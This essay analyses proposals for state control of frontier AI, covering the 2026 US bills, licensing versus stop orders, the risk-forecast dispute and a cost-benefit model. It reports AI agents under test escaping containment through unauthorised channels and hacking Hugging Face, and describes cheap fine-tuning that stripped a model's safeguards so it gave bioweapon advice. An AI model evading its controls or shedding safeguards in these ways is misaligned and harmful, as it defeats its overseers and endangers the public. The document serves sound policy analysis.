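# State control of powerful AI as a response to catastrophic risk: the legal and political objections

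## Forms of state control over AI and the terms of the dispute

State control of artificial intelligence (AI) means any government power to decide who may build or use the most capable AI models, and on what terms. It ranges from requiring companies to publish a safety plan to owning the companies outright. American politicians proposed many such measures in 2026, after AI agents carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and the heads of several AI companies publicly warned about their own technology. Congress has enacted none of them. At the start of December, lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain, AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Most of the proposals and lawsuits are in the United States, so American law largely sets the terms of the dispute. The European Union, which passed its AI Act in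 2024, is the main comparison.

### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of firms build. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines it as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, and notes that the term has critics. This definition keeps up with the technology, but nobody can apply it to a model that is still in training. Drafters of laws therefore look for something measurable. A bill before the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers any general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that, over the preceding three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at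 least $10 billion on AI development. Computing power is an imperfect measure of capability, since better algorithms get more out of the same computation. A Commerce Department official could raise the bill's threshold but not lower it, so the bill would not cover a model trained with less computation, even if efficiency gains had made it dangerous.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or very large economic damage, up to human extinction. Legislators and campaigners often have different ends of that range in mind. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: (1) giving help that is not publicly available towards a chemical,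 biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; (2) without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or (3) evading the control of its developer or user. Something similar to the third happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cited the episode when he proposed to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

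The larger fear concerns superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the attempt to build it is "comparable to playing Russian roulette", and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. These are personal judgements, and no one has a way to measure the probability. The term "catastrophic risk" covers both the outcomes they fear and an incident that injures 50 people, though the two differ greatly in scale.

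### The steps from disclosure to ownership

The weakest form of state control is a disclosure duty, which requires a developer to publish or report certain facts but otherwise lets it decide for itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department. A developer that refused would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have related statutes.

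Under mandatory testing, a developer must also test its model or let someone else test it, but this requirement alone does not give the examiner a veto over release. The EU's AI Act already obliges companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to evaluate them, as Schuett and colleagues describe. The FRONTIER Act would go further by making each of the biggest developers hire an independent evaluator, a body outside both the developer and the government that tests models and reports what it finds. The daily fine for refusal is again up to $1 million. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 only invites developers to give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before launch. Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, points out that submission is voluntary, so a company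 that declines breaks no law.

With a stop order the final decision passes to the state. A stop order is a binding command to halt the development, release or use of a model that would otherwise be lawful. The FRONTIER Act would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobedience and criminal liability if the disobedience is wilful. Washington has already achieved much the same effect by other means. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on June 12, 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

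Under a licensing regime, building or releasing a model is unlawful until a public authority permits it, whereas a stop-order regime allows release unless the government intervenes. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would require companies to obtain authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and a further approval before deployment, both under a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, and no official could license an exception. Individuals who defied the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and MeriTalk reports that a court action could dissolve the company. Representative Pramila Jayapal would license AI companies as well as their riskier products. Under her framework,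 which she has not introduced as a bill, Congress itself would approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would handle smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

Under partial ownership, the government holds shares in the developer. Sanders has proposed that the largest AI companies hand over half their stock as a one-time tax. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) recounts that the federal government already has a stake in the chipmaker Intel and that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. How much control the government gains depends on the votes attached to its shares. Kalash favours passive holdings in a separate public fund, which would give the state income but almost no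 say. A company would owe the tax whether or not it agreed, but it could turn down a negotiated stake and lose only what the government offered in return.

Total state control is government ownership or exclusive direction of frontier AI development, with private development forbidden or subordinate. Officials would make every important decision, and a developer that objected would no longer hold the models or have the right to train new ones independently. None of the bills above goes that far. The best-known speculation about total state control is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote about governments taking over the leading AI companies. Kalash thinks a seizure is unlikely in most democracies.

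### How US law creates such a power

A federal power over private companies normally starts with a statute. Both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or two thirds of each house override his veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, the minority's right to prolong debate. Congress names an agency in the statute to carry it out and usually leaves the details to that agency, which publishes draft rules, takes public comments and issues final rules. A company that thinks the agency has gone too far can sue, and a judge can strike down an agency's order that exceeds the statute. The Constitution limits Congress, agencies and courts, and because courts interpret it, a judge can also strike down the statute itself as unconstitutional.

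The FRONTIER Act would divide the work among Congress, the executive branch and the courts. Congress would define catastrophic risk. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would then have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, and a developer under a stop order could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on the same subjects. Congress can do this because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, an effect called preemption.

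Without a new statute, a president can direct federal agencies and use powers that older laws gave him for other purposes, as with the export controls of June 2026, but he cannot create a general licensing duty by executive order alone. The executive branch also set up the government's AI testing centre, originally named the AI Safety Institute, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June 2026 that Congress had never formally authorised it. The centre's third and current name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

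Congress may not have the votes to pass a statute. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Their Senate majority is four short of the 60 votes they would need, and Trump, whose administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates, can veto bills until January 2029. Bills still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

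### The camps

Advocates of licensing compare AI to other dangerous industries. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, backed Jayapal's plan, arguing that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have long had to meet public terms before they do business, as Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues for public ownership on the ground that AI draws on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and that humanity should therefore share the wealth. His argument is mainly about who profits, and a person could accept it without believing in catastrophic risk.

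In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, or outright government ownership, from "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes and profit-sharing. He rejects both, and also counts calls for a global ban on AI development among the extreme proposals. He would accept broad-based taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

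Between these positions are people who want narrow rules with outside checks. They include Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic, which has circulated its own draft bill. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could ask for a halt but only a federal judge could order one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic would be subject to the law it is drafting, which affects how much weight its support deserves.

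These positions do not closely follow party lines. Obernolte is a Republican and Trahan is a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has worked with Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models. Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and charters, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* Sanders has joined Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Trump, in opposing data centres. Trump resists binding safety rules, yet in June 2026 he said his team would "look into" giving the public a stake in AI companies, and that his voters' economic views and Sanders's "aren't that far apart". According to Buntz, Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, helped talk Trump out of an order with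 a 90-day review window in May. By September, AP's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* listed Musk among the technology leaders at odds with Trump over government oversight.

### The four objections

Critics of state control make four main objections, and one that rules out government ownership may barely weaken the case for a disclosure rule. The custody argument holds that the state should not have powerful information-analysis technology because it is likely to misuse the technology or lose control of it. Another objection is regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry steers regulation toward its own interest and away from the public's. If that happened here, the largest AI firms would shape the rules meant to restrain them.

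Overreach is the use of a public power beyond its legal authority, or for a purpose other than the one the legislature granted it for. Anthropic's litigation against the US government, which banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026, has made this the most immediate of the four objections. The remaining objection is that the law forbids much of what reformers propose, whatever its merits. The US Constitution protects speech, possibly including some of what AI developers publish, and both American and European law limit the powers a legislature can delegate to a regulator.

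## Whether an uncertain catastrophe justifies acting before harm occurs

Most law acts after harm has happened. A factory that poisons a river pays damages or a fine, and other factories take more care because they saw it pay. Licences and stop orders act earlier: an official can restrain a developer that has hurt nobody and perhaps never would. Anyone who wants that power for frontier AI has to explain why waiting would be worse. The usual explanation has five premises:

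1. The harm could be vast and irreversible.
2. Developers would not bear its full cost, so they take more risk than is good for everyone else.
3. Liability after the event would come too late, or would exceed any firm's assets.
4. Government action in advance would lower the risk.
5. It would do so at an acceptable cost.

The argument holds only if all five claims are true. A person could agree that markets and courts will fail to prevent a catastrophe and still doubt that officials would do better.

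### The case for control in advance

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin defend versions of all five. They want officials to oversee how companies design, train and test AI, as well as what people later do with it.

Arbel and colleagues count extinction among the possible harms, but much smaller mistakes can also be impossible to undo. They describe an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a language model made by Meta how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model, which had cost an estimated $5 million to train, refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed its safeguards, and it gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues admit that getting the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological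 weapon. The experiment still matters to the question of when the state should act, because no order can retrieve every copy of a model once a company has released it for download.

Arbel and colleagues also cite two earlier writers on catastrophe. Cass Sunstein, a law professor, proposed recasting the precautionary principle, which tells regulators to act before they have proof of danger, as an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". It would apply only where nobody can assign a probability to a potential catastrophe. Richard Posner, then a federal judge, wrote in 2004 that such dangers call for "serious consideration to increasing our efforts at prevention", which falls well short of saying that they justify action before harm occurs. Posner had bioterrorism in mind, but Arbel and colleagues think his reasoning also applies to AI.

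The premise about developers' incentives rests on competition and on the limit to what a company can lose. The company that launches first wins customers, and Arbel and colleagues say that most AI companies had spent very little on safety research. A hypothetical firm worth $1 trillion that caused $20 trillion of damage could pay for at most 5 percent of it. James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues in *Rules for Robots*, however, that firms often have strong reasons to fix problems that threaten their finances or reputation. He cites OpenAI's pledge to spend 20 percent of its computing power on safety research. His argument is plausible for ordinary failures, which a firm survives and its customers remember, but less so for damage greater than the firm's worth, because a bankrupt company loses nothing more when the damage doubles.

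Arbel and colleagues expect liability to suffer from overworked courts, slow enforcement, penalties too small to deter, and harms that victims cannot trace to a particular wrongdoer. They would keep lawsuits as a supplement to advance review. Lawsuits could not provide a remedy after human extinction, because there would be no survivors to bring them.

Their argument that government action would work is weaker. They say that preventing the creation of a dangerous system is more effective than managing it afterwards, and they cite an accident at OpenAI in which a coding error reversed the sign of the reward in a training run. The model learned to write the kind of text that human raters had scored lowest, and the staff, who were asleep, noticed only when training had finished. The accident is a good reason to monitor training runs but a weaker reason to license them, because an official reviewing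 the plan beforehand would have found it sound and missed the bug. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, expect AI to be harder to regulate well than earlier new technologies, where the record is already mixed. Whether early government action would work depends heavily on how well tests detect dangerous models.

To address the drawbacks of regulation, Arbel and colleagues appeal to maximin, a rule for choosing under uncertainty that favors the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. They add that regulation need not mean a ban, that officials could relax the rules in an emergency, and that later generations could decide to speed up. Their opponents list more drawbacks. Yun (2024), in *The Folly of AI Regulation*, points out that a rule can cure the harm it targets and still leave society worse off if it slows innovation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds biased enforcement and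 regulatory capture as hidden drawbacks of legislating early.

Maximin ignores probability, so on its own it would base policy on the most frightening outcome, however unlikely. Arbel and colleagues avoid this by applying it only to "non-trivial" risks, but identifying those requires a rough estimate of their probability. State control also has a worst outcome. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay in favour of faster development, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime holds power for ever and so ends human potential much as extinction would. If state control of AI could lead to such a regime, maximin no longer clearly favours control.

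### McGinnis's case against regulating

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, Northwestern University law professor John O. McGinnis (2022) rejects the premises about regulation's effectiveness and drawbacks. He argues that the existential risks of AI are neither imminent nor probable, and that regulators could not tell which lines of research create them, so regulation would hold back AI in general. The chapter also argues that rules in one country might help rogue states to threaten democracies, and that international rules would not work because it is difficult or impossible to verify that no one in another country is doing forbidden research. McGinnis concludes that governments should instead subsidise AI that poses no existential threat, which he says would also build up knowledge of the dangers.

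The claim about regulators' ignorance is partly right, because nobody can list the ideas that lead to a dangerous system. The FRONTIER Act's computing and spending thresholds let an official apply the rule without understanding the research, but they also cover large models that are harmless. McGinnis's own remedy, however, requires some of the judgement he says regulators lack. *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010) proposes that panels of computer and cognitive scientists award grants to projects that would advance AI with suitable safeguards, much as the National Institutes of Health funds medicine. If experts can pick out the safer projects for a grant, they can also advise a regulator. McGinnis could fairly reply that a mistaken grant does less damage than a mistaken ban, but that argument is about how much harm errors do, and it gives up the claim that nobody can tell which projects are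 dangerous.

McGinnis was responding to a proposal that the United States abandon the technology altogether, which he argued would only give rogue states more reason to develop it. Arbel and colleagues reply that the leading research is in the United States and China, with a smaller share in Europe, and that China and the European Union had regulated AI development more actively than the United States had. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) goes further and argues that national security needs stronger rules. He calls the belief that a country becomes safer by dropping safety rules to win the race "Regulation Sacrifice".

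Neither reply shows that China would match an American halt. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI*, Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to help defend itself when it was attacked in July 2026. Useful models are therefore available from developers that no American licensing office could shut down. A rival gains very little when an American company has to publish a safety plan, but could gain a lot from a long pause.

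McGinnis's argument about verification has aged worst. He wrote in 2010 that a nuclear bomb needs substantial infrastructure, whereas "artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage". The FRONTIER Act's $10 billion spending threshold suggests how much frontier development now costs. Work on that scale needs large data centres, which inspectors could find much more easily than a garage, although seeing the building would not tell them what its owner was training. Somebody could still alter a released model in a garage, as the $200 experiment showed. An international agreement might therefore be able to police the training of frontier models, but it could do little about copies already in circulation.

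Governments can use subsidies alongside control. Arbel and colleagues support both, and propose grants for research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Such research may show that a certain kind of system is dangerous, but funding it gives nobody the power to stop a company from building that system anyway.

The remaining claim is that the danger is remote. In the 2010 essay, McGinnis traced the fear to a habit of imagining machines as people. He argued that humans put themselves first because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and that AI need not share that history. He did not rule out a hostile system, but thought indifference to human welfare was the more likely problem, and that programmers could fix it by making the system weigh human values.

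### The containment failures of 2026

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure to reach the internet, and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. A research model that OpenAI had kept internal was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks it had set.

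This fits McGinnis's picture of indifference better than any story about a machine that hates people, but it is harder to square with his confidence in his proposed remedy. Sixteen years after he wrote, OpenAI, a leading developer, could not reliably keep its models within their assigned tasks, though it had deliberately loosened the safeguards for the test. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI 2026) noted in August that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the preceding weeks. The inclusion of the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, bears on the premise that government action lowers risk, because testing remains hazardous when the state does it instead of a company.

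The attack directly supports the premise about liability, because a company cannot sue an attacker it cannot identify. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was responsible, and that the answer came out only when OpenAI's staff disclosed it. But the attack also shows a weakness in licensing only the release of models. OpenAI had not released the main model involved, so a licence that applied at release would not have covered it, whereas a development licence or a stop order covering development would have.

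The incident is weak evidence that AI could cause human extinction. The EU's AI Act recognises four kinds of "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds only the last plausible in this case. The agents in July did nothing close to what wiping out humanity would require: continuing to operate after people had discovered them, acquiring the means to kill on an enormous scale, and defeating every attempt to stop them.

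An event should also change people's minds only to the extent that one side expected it more than the other. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accident" for a failure that a complex and tightly connected system will produce sooner or later, without any unusual cause. Someone who thinks AI will never threaten human survival can still expect many such accidents. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote in Fortune that the hack was just a matter of time and exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy. Many people who disagree about extinction could agree with her about the hack.

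So the incidents should raise anyone's estimate of the risk of a large cyberattack by AI agents quite a lot, and their estimate of the risk of extinction by less. McGinnis's "not imminent" now looks wrong for cyberattacks of that kind. But his chapter was about existential threats, and he can still say that nobody has observed one developing.

### Whether guesses about extinction can guide policy

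Incidents may not settle how likely extinction is, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters cannot settle it either. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in one of three ways, none of which works for extinction by AI.

The most familiar way to estimate a risk is to count similar events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters have compared AI to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither comparison shows whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Another way is to reason from a trusted model. Nobody has watched a catastrophic asteroid impact, but astronomers can estimate the chance of one because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can model how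 frequency falls as size rises. Forecasters have no comparably trusted model of technological progress.

What remains is personal judgement, and judgements vary enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, tried to persuade one another. This is how they rated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

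| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The upper figure for the experts is at least 100 times the lower figure for the superforecasters. Few participants changed their minds.

Track records cannot show whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it faithfully, while the other never reports less than 1 percent, even for much rarer events. Under one common scoring method, the honest forecaster would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better. A habit of exaggerating very rare dangers is therefore practically undetectable. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers have this habit, because people who think AI will transform the world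 are more likely to go into AI research.

Their conclusion rests partly on the political principle that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say the state owes an explanation to those the restrictions would burden, such as companies that rely on freely downloadable models, and that a guess is not an adequate explanation.

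Tokson (2024), one of the three law professors who made the case for advance control, objects in his reply, *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, that the principle about controversial beliefs would rule out a huge amount of existing law. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities, and scholars have defended regulation under uncertainty for over a century. Tokson concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater than in those fields.

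He also thinks that forecasters have more evidence than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. He splits extinction into steps, estimates the probability of each from precedent, and multiplies the probabilities. A forecaster can estimate the chance that someone builds a system more capable than humans by looking at narrow tasks where machines already win, such as chess and Go. Existing failures, such as a system that learned to "sort" data quickly by deleting it, help in estimating the chance that such a system's goals diverge from ours. To estimate what happens next, a forecaster can look at other species, which have gone extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet.

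Splitting the problem up helps readers criticise the reasoning, but it does not make the answer precise. If reasonable people put each of the three steps anywhere between 10 and 50 percent, to use invented figures, the product runs from 0.1 percent to 12.5 percent. That is more than a hundredfold spread, about as wide as the tournament's. The precedents are also open to dispute, since no species has been driven out by something it designed. Tokson's other evidence is a survey in which a majority of AI experts gave a 10 percent or higher chance of extinction or something equivalent. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* quotes a statement in which hundreds of researchers and public figures ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The survey and the statement show that the worry is widespread among people who know the technology, but they do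 not show how the experts got their numbers.

Sceptics also rely on a doubtful comparison. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* dismisses the fear as the latest in a series of panics, citing a magazine's announcement in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine. This dismissal is also a forecast, based on earlier predictions of doom that failed. If animal extinctions are too unlike AI to support a probability, so are old predictions of famine, and uncertainty about the danger is a poor reason to be confident that it is small.

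Narayanan and Kapoor argue more convincingly than Tokson about the numbers, but less convincingly about what follows from them. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own reasoning, explaining a policy matters most when it imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly. Their argument is therefore strong against a ban or a restriction on open models, but much weaker against a duty to report accidents, which would be useful even if the risk of extinction were zero.

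### Weighing the risk against the cost of control

A simple inequality brings the premises together. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe without control and p′ the chance with it. If the catastrophe would cost L, control saves (p − p′) × L on average. On the other side is C, the cost of control itself, which includes lost innovation as well as paperwork. There is also the danger that officials abuse their new power. Call the added chance of that q, and the cost of the abuse A. Control is worth having if:

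(p − p′) × L > C + q × A

Every number in the following example is invented. A catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, and control cuts its probability from 2 percent to 1 percent. Control costs $2 trillion. It adds a 1 percent chance of state abuse that would cost $200 trillion. The benefit is 1 percent of $1,000 trillion, or $10 trillion. The cost is $2 trillion plus 1 percent of $200 trillion, or $4 trillion. Control is worth having, but the answer is easy to overturn:

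| Invented case | p′ | q | A ($ trillion) | Benefit ($ trillion) | Total cost ($ trillion) | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control halves the risk | 1% | 1% | 200 | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Control barely lowers the risk | 1.9% | 1% | 200 | 1 | 4 | No |
| Officials are likelier to abuse it | 1% | 5% | 200 | 10 | 12 | No |
| Abuse is as bad as the catastrophe | 1% | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 12 | No |

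When control barely lowers the risk, its $1 trillion benefit is less than its $2 trillion cost, even if officials are perfectly honest. When control halves the risk, whether it is worthwhile depends on q, and it breaks even when q is 4 percent. A regulator therefore has to be both competent and trustworthy, because a serious enough failing in either respect makes control not worthwhile. If McGinnis is right that national rules strengthen rogue states, p′ could even be higher than p. The benefit would then be negative, and the policy would fail at any cost above zero.

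The last row of the table bears on a common argument, that extinction is so bad that almost any measure against it must be justified. Broughel warns against this kind of reasoning under the name "Pascal's mugging", in which someone wins every argument by describing a large enough disaster, however unlikely. The inequality shows where it goes wrong. If permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction, then A equals L, and dividing both sides by L gives:

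p − p′ > C/L + q

However large the stakes (L), state control is justified only if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than it increases the probability of tyranny (q). Higher stakes make the ordinary costs of regulation (C) relatively smaller, since C/L shrinks, but they do not reduce q.

The dispute over forecasts also affects whether control is worth its cost. This example uses the invented costs from the first row and again assumes that control halves the risk, but it takes the probability of catastrophe from the real medians in the forecasting tournament. With the AI experts' 3 percent, the benefit is $15 trillion, well above the $4 trillion cost of control. With the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, the benefit is $1.9 trillion, which is less than the cost. A government that wanted to justify an expensive measure would have to say which group it believed and why.

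The calculation would also have to be done separately for each form of control. A duty to disclose safety plans imposes little burden and gives officials hardly any power to abuse, so a very small reduction in risk would justify it. A licence imposes a greater burden and lets an official refuse permission. Government ownership might reduce the risk of a private accident even further, but it would give officials control of the most capable models, and q is meant to measure the possibility that officials would abuse them.

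## How licences and stop orders would work

If an agency fails to act because it is short of staff or cannot decide, a licensing rule keeps every covered model off the market, while a stop-order rule, like voluntary review, keeps none off. Usually, a licence applicant also has to prove that its model is safe enough, while an official who issues a stop order has to prove that the model is dangerous. A legislature can mix the two approaches. Under the American drug law of 1938, manufacturers had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to refuse. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI, reports that Congress raised the limit to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

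Stop orders suit models that run on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch the models off. No order can recall a model already published for download, so anyone who worries mainly about such models has a reason to prefer a licence, even though waiting for one delays release.

### A licence step by step

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treated licensing as one option among several. Its 24 authors, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, did not all endorse every claim. The paper argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough, because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, released models are hard to control, and copies spread quickly. It suggested that a government could empower an authority to punish developers that broke safety standards, or could license the release of models and perhaps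 their development too. A year later, *Certified Safe* proposed licensing and set out a procedure based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft.

A licensing authority must first decide which models need a licence. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models by the dangerous things they could do, but concede that this definition is too imprecise for a regulation and suggest starting with a computing threshold, as the FRONTIER Act does. *Certified Safe* applies its threshold to the computation a developer plans to use, so the developer knows before it starts whether it needs a licence. The paper lists the possibility that a threshold will cover harmless models as one of the scheme's five main difficulties.

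The developer submits its first application before training. The application describes the model, gives a timetable, forecasts how the model's abilities will grow, and shows that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. During the run, the regulator can check the model's abilities against the forecast. If a half-trained model can already do things that the developer expected only at the end, or never expected, the developer does not understand the run well enough to promise that it will stay safe.

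During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements that the model must meet before anyone may deploy it, and the developer plans experiments to show that it meets each one. This is the hardest step to copy from aviation. *Certified Safe* admits that someone would have to write a specific and complete list, then invent reliable experiments for every item.

The experiments take place after training. In *Certified Safe*, the developer has to demonstrate compliance, and the regulator decides whether the results are good enough. Anderljung and colleagues also want outside experts to examine models, partly because a developer has less reason to be strict when it assesses its own model. Under *Certified Safe*, if the model passes, the regulator would issue a card stating the conditions of legal use and the safety measures that must continue after release. Anderljung and colleagues would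 likewise allow intermediate outcomes, such as release with extra safeguards, and would repeat the assessment if people later found new abilities in the model.

A time limit on licence decisions matters more for AI models than for most products. A drug can earn money for many years after a six-month review, but a rival may overtake an AI model before the six months are up. Without a limit, an official could also refuse a licence by never answering.

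A developer that was refused a licence would normally appeal within the agency, if the statute allowed it, and then sue. American judges usually ask whether the official obeyed the statute and gave adequate reasons, not whether they would have granted the licence themselves. The developer might also argue that requiring a licence to publish a model is a prior restraint, meaning a ban on expression imposed before publication. Unless a court ordered otherwise, the model would stay off the market during the appeal and lawsuit, so even a developer that won could miss the months when the model was worth most.

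### The American instruments of 2026

Sanders's bill and Jayapal's charter plan would create licences. The measures with more support in Washington mostly rely on voluntary review or stop orders instead.

Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets up voluntary review. It directs officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. The government gets up to 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that some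 industry officials had wanted to cut the 90-day window in the rejected May draft to 14 days.

This order gives no official the power to refuse permission, so it needs no standard for refusal and no appeal. Its tests cover only hacking, not biological weapons. The order expressly gives no authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but that clause limits only the section on frontier models. It does not affect older powers, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two models later in June. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Commerce Department had barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time and so had to cut off everyone.

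The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, has the most detailed stop-order procedure. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that phrase as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or very large damage. On a literal reading, the Secretary could act on a risk that exists now even if the disaster might be years away. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly, and the sponsors could settle the question by specifying how soon and how likely the harm must be.

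The procedure has four stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides in writing that the danger is too urgent. The order lasts 45 days at most.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer.
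3. The Secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one, which needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding each time.
4. The developer can then challenge the final order in federal court. The court can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

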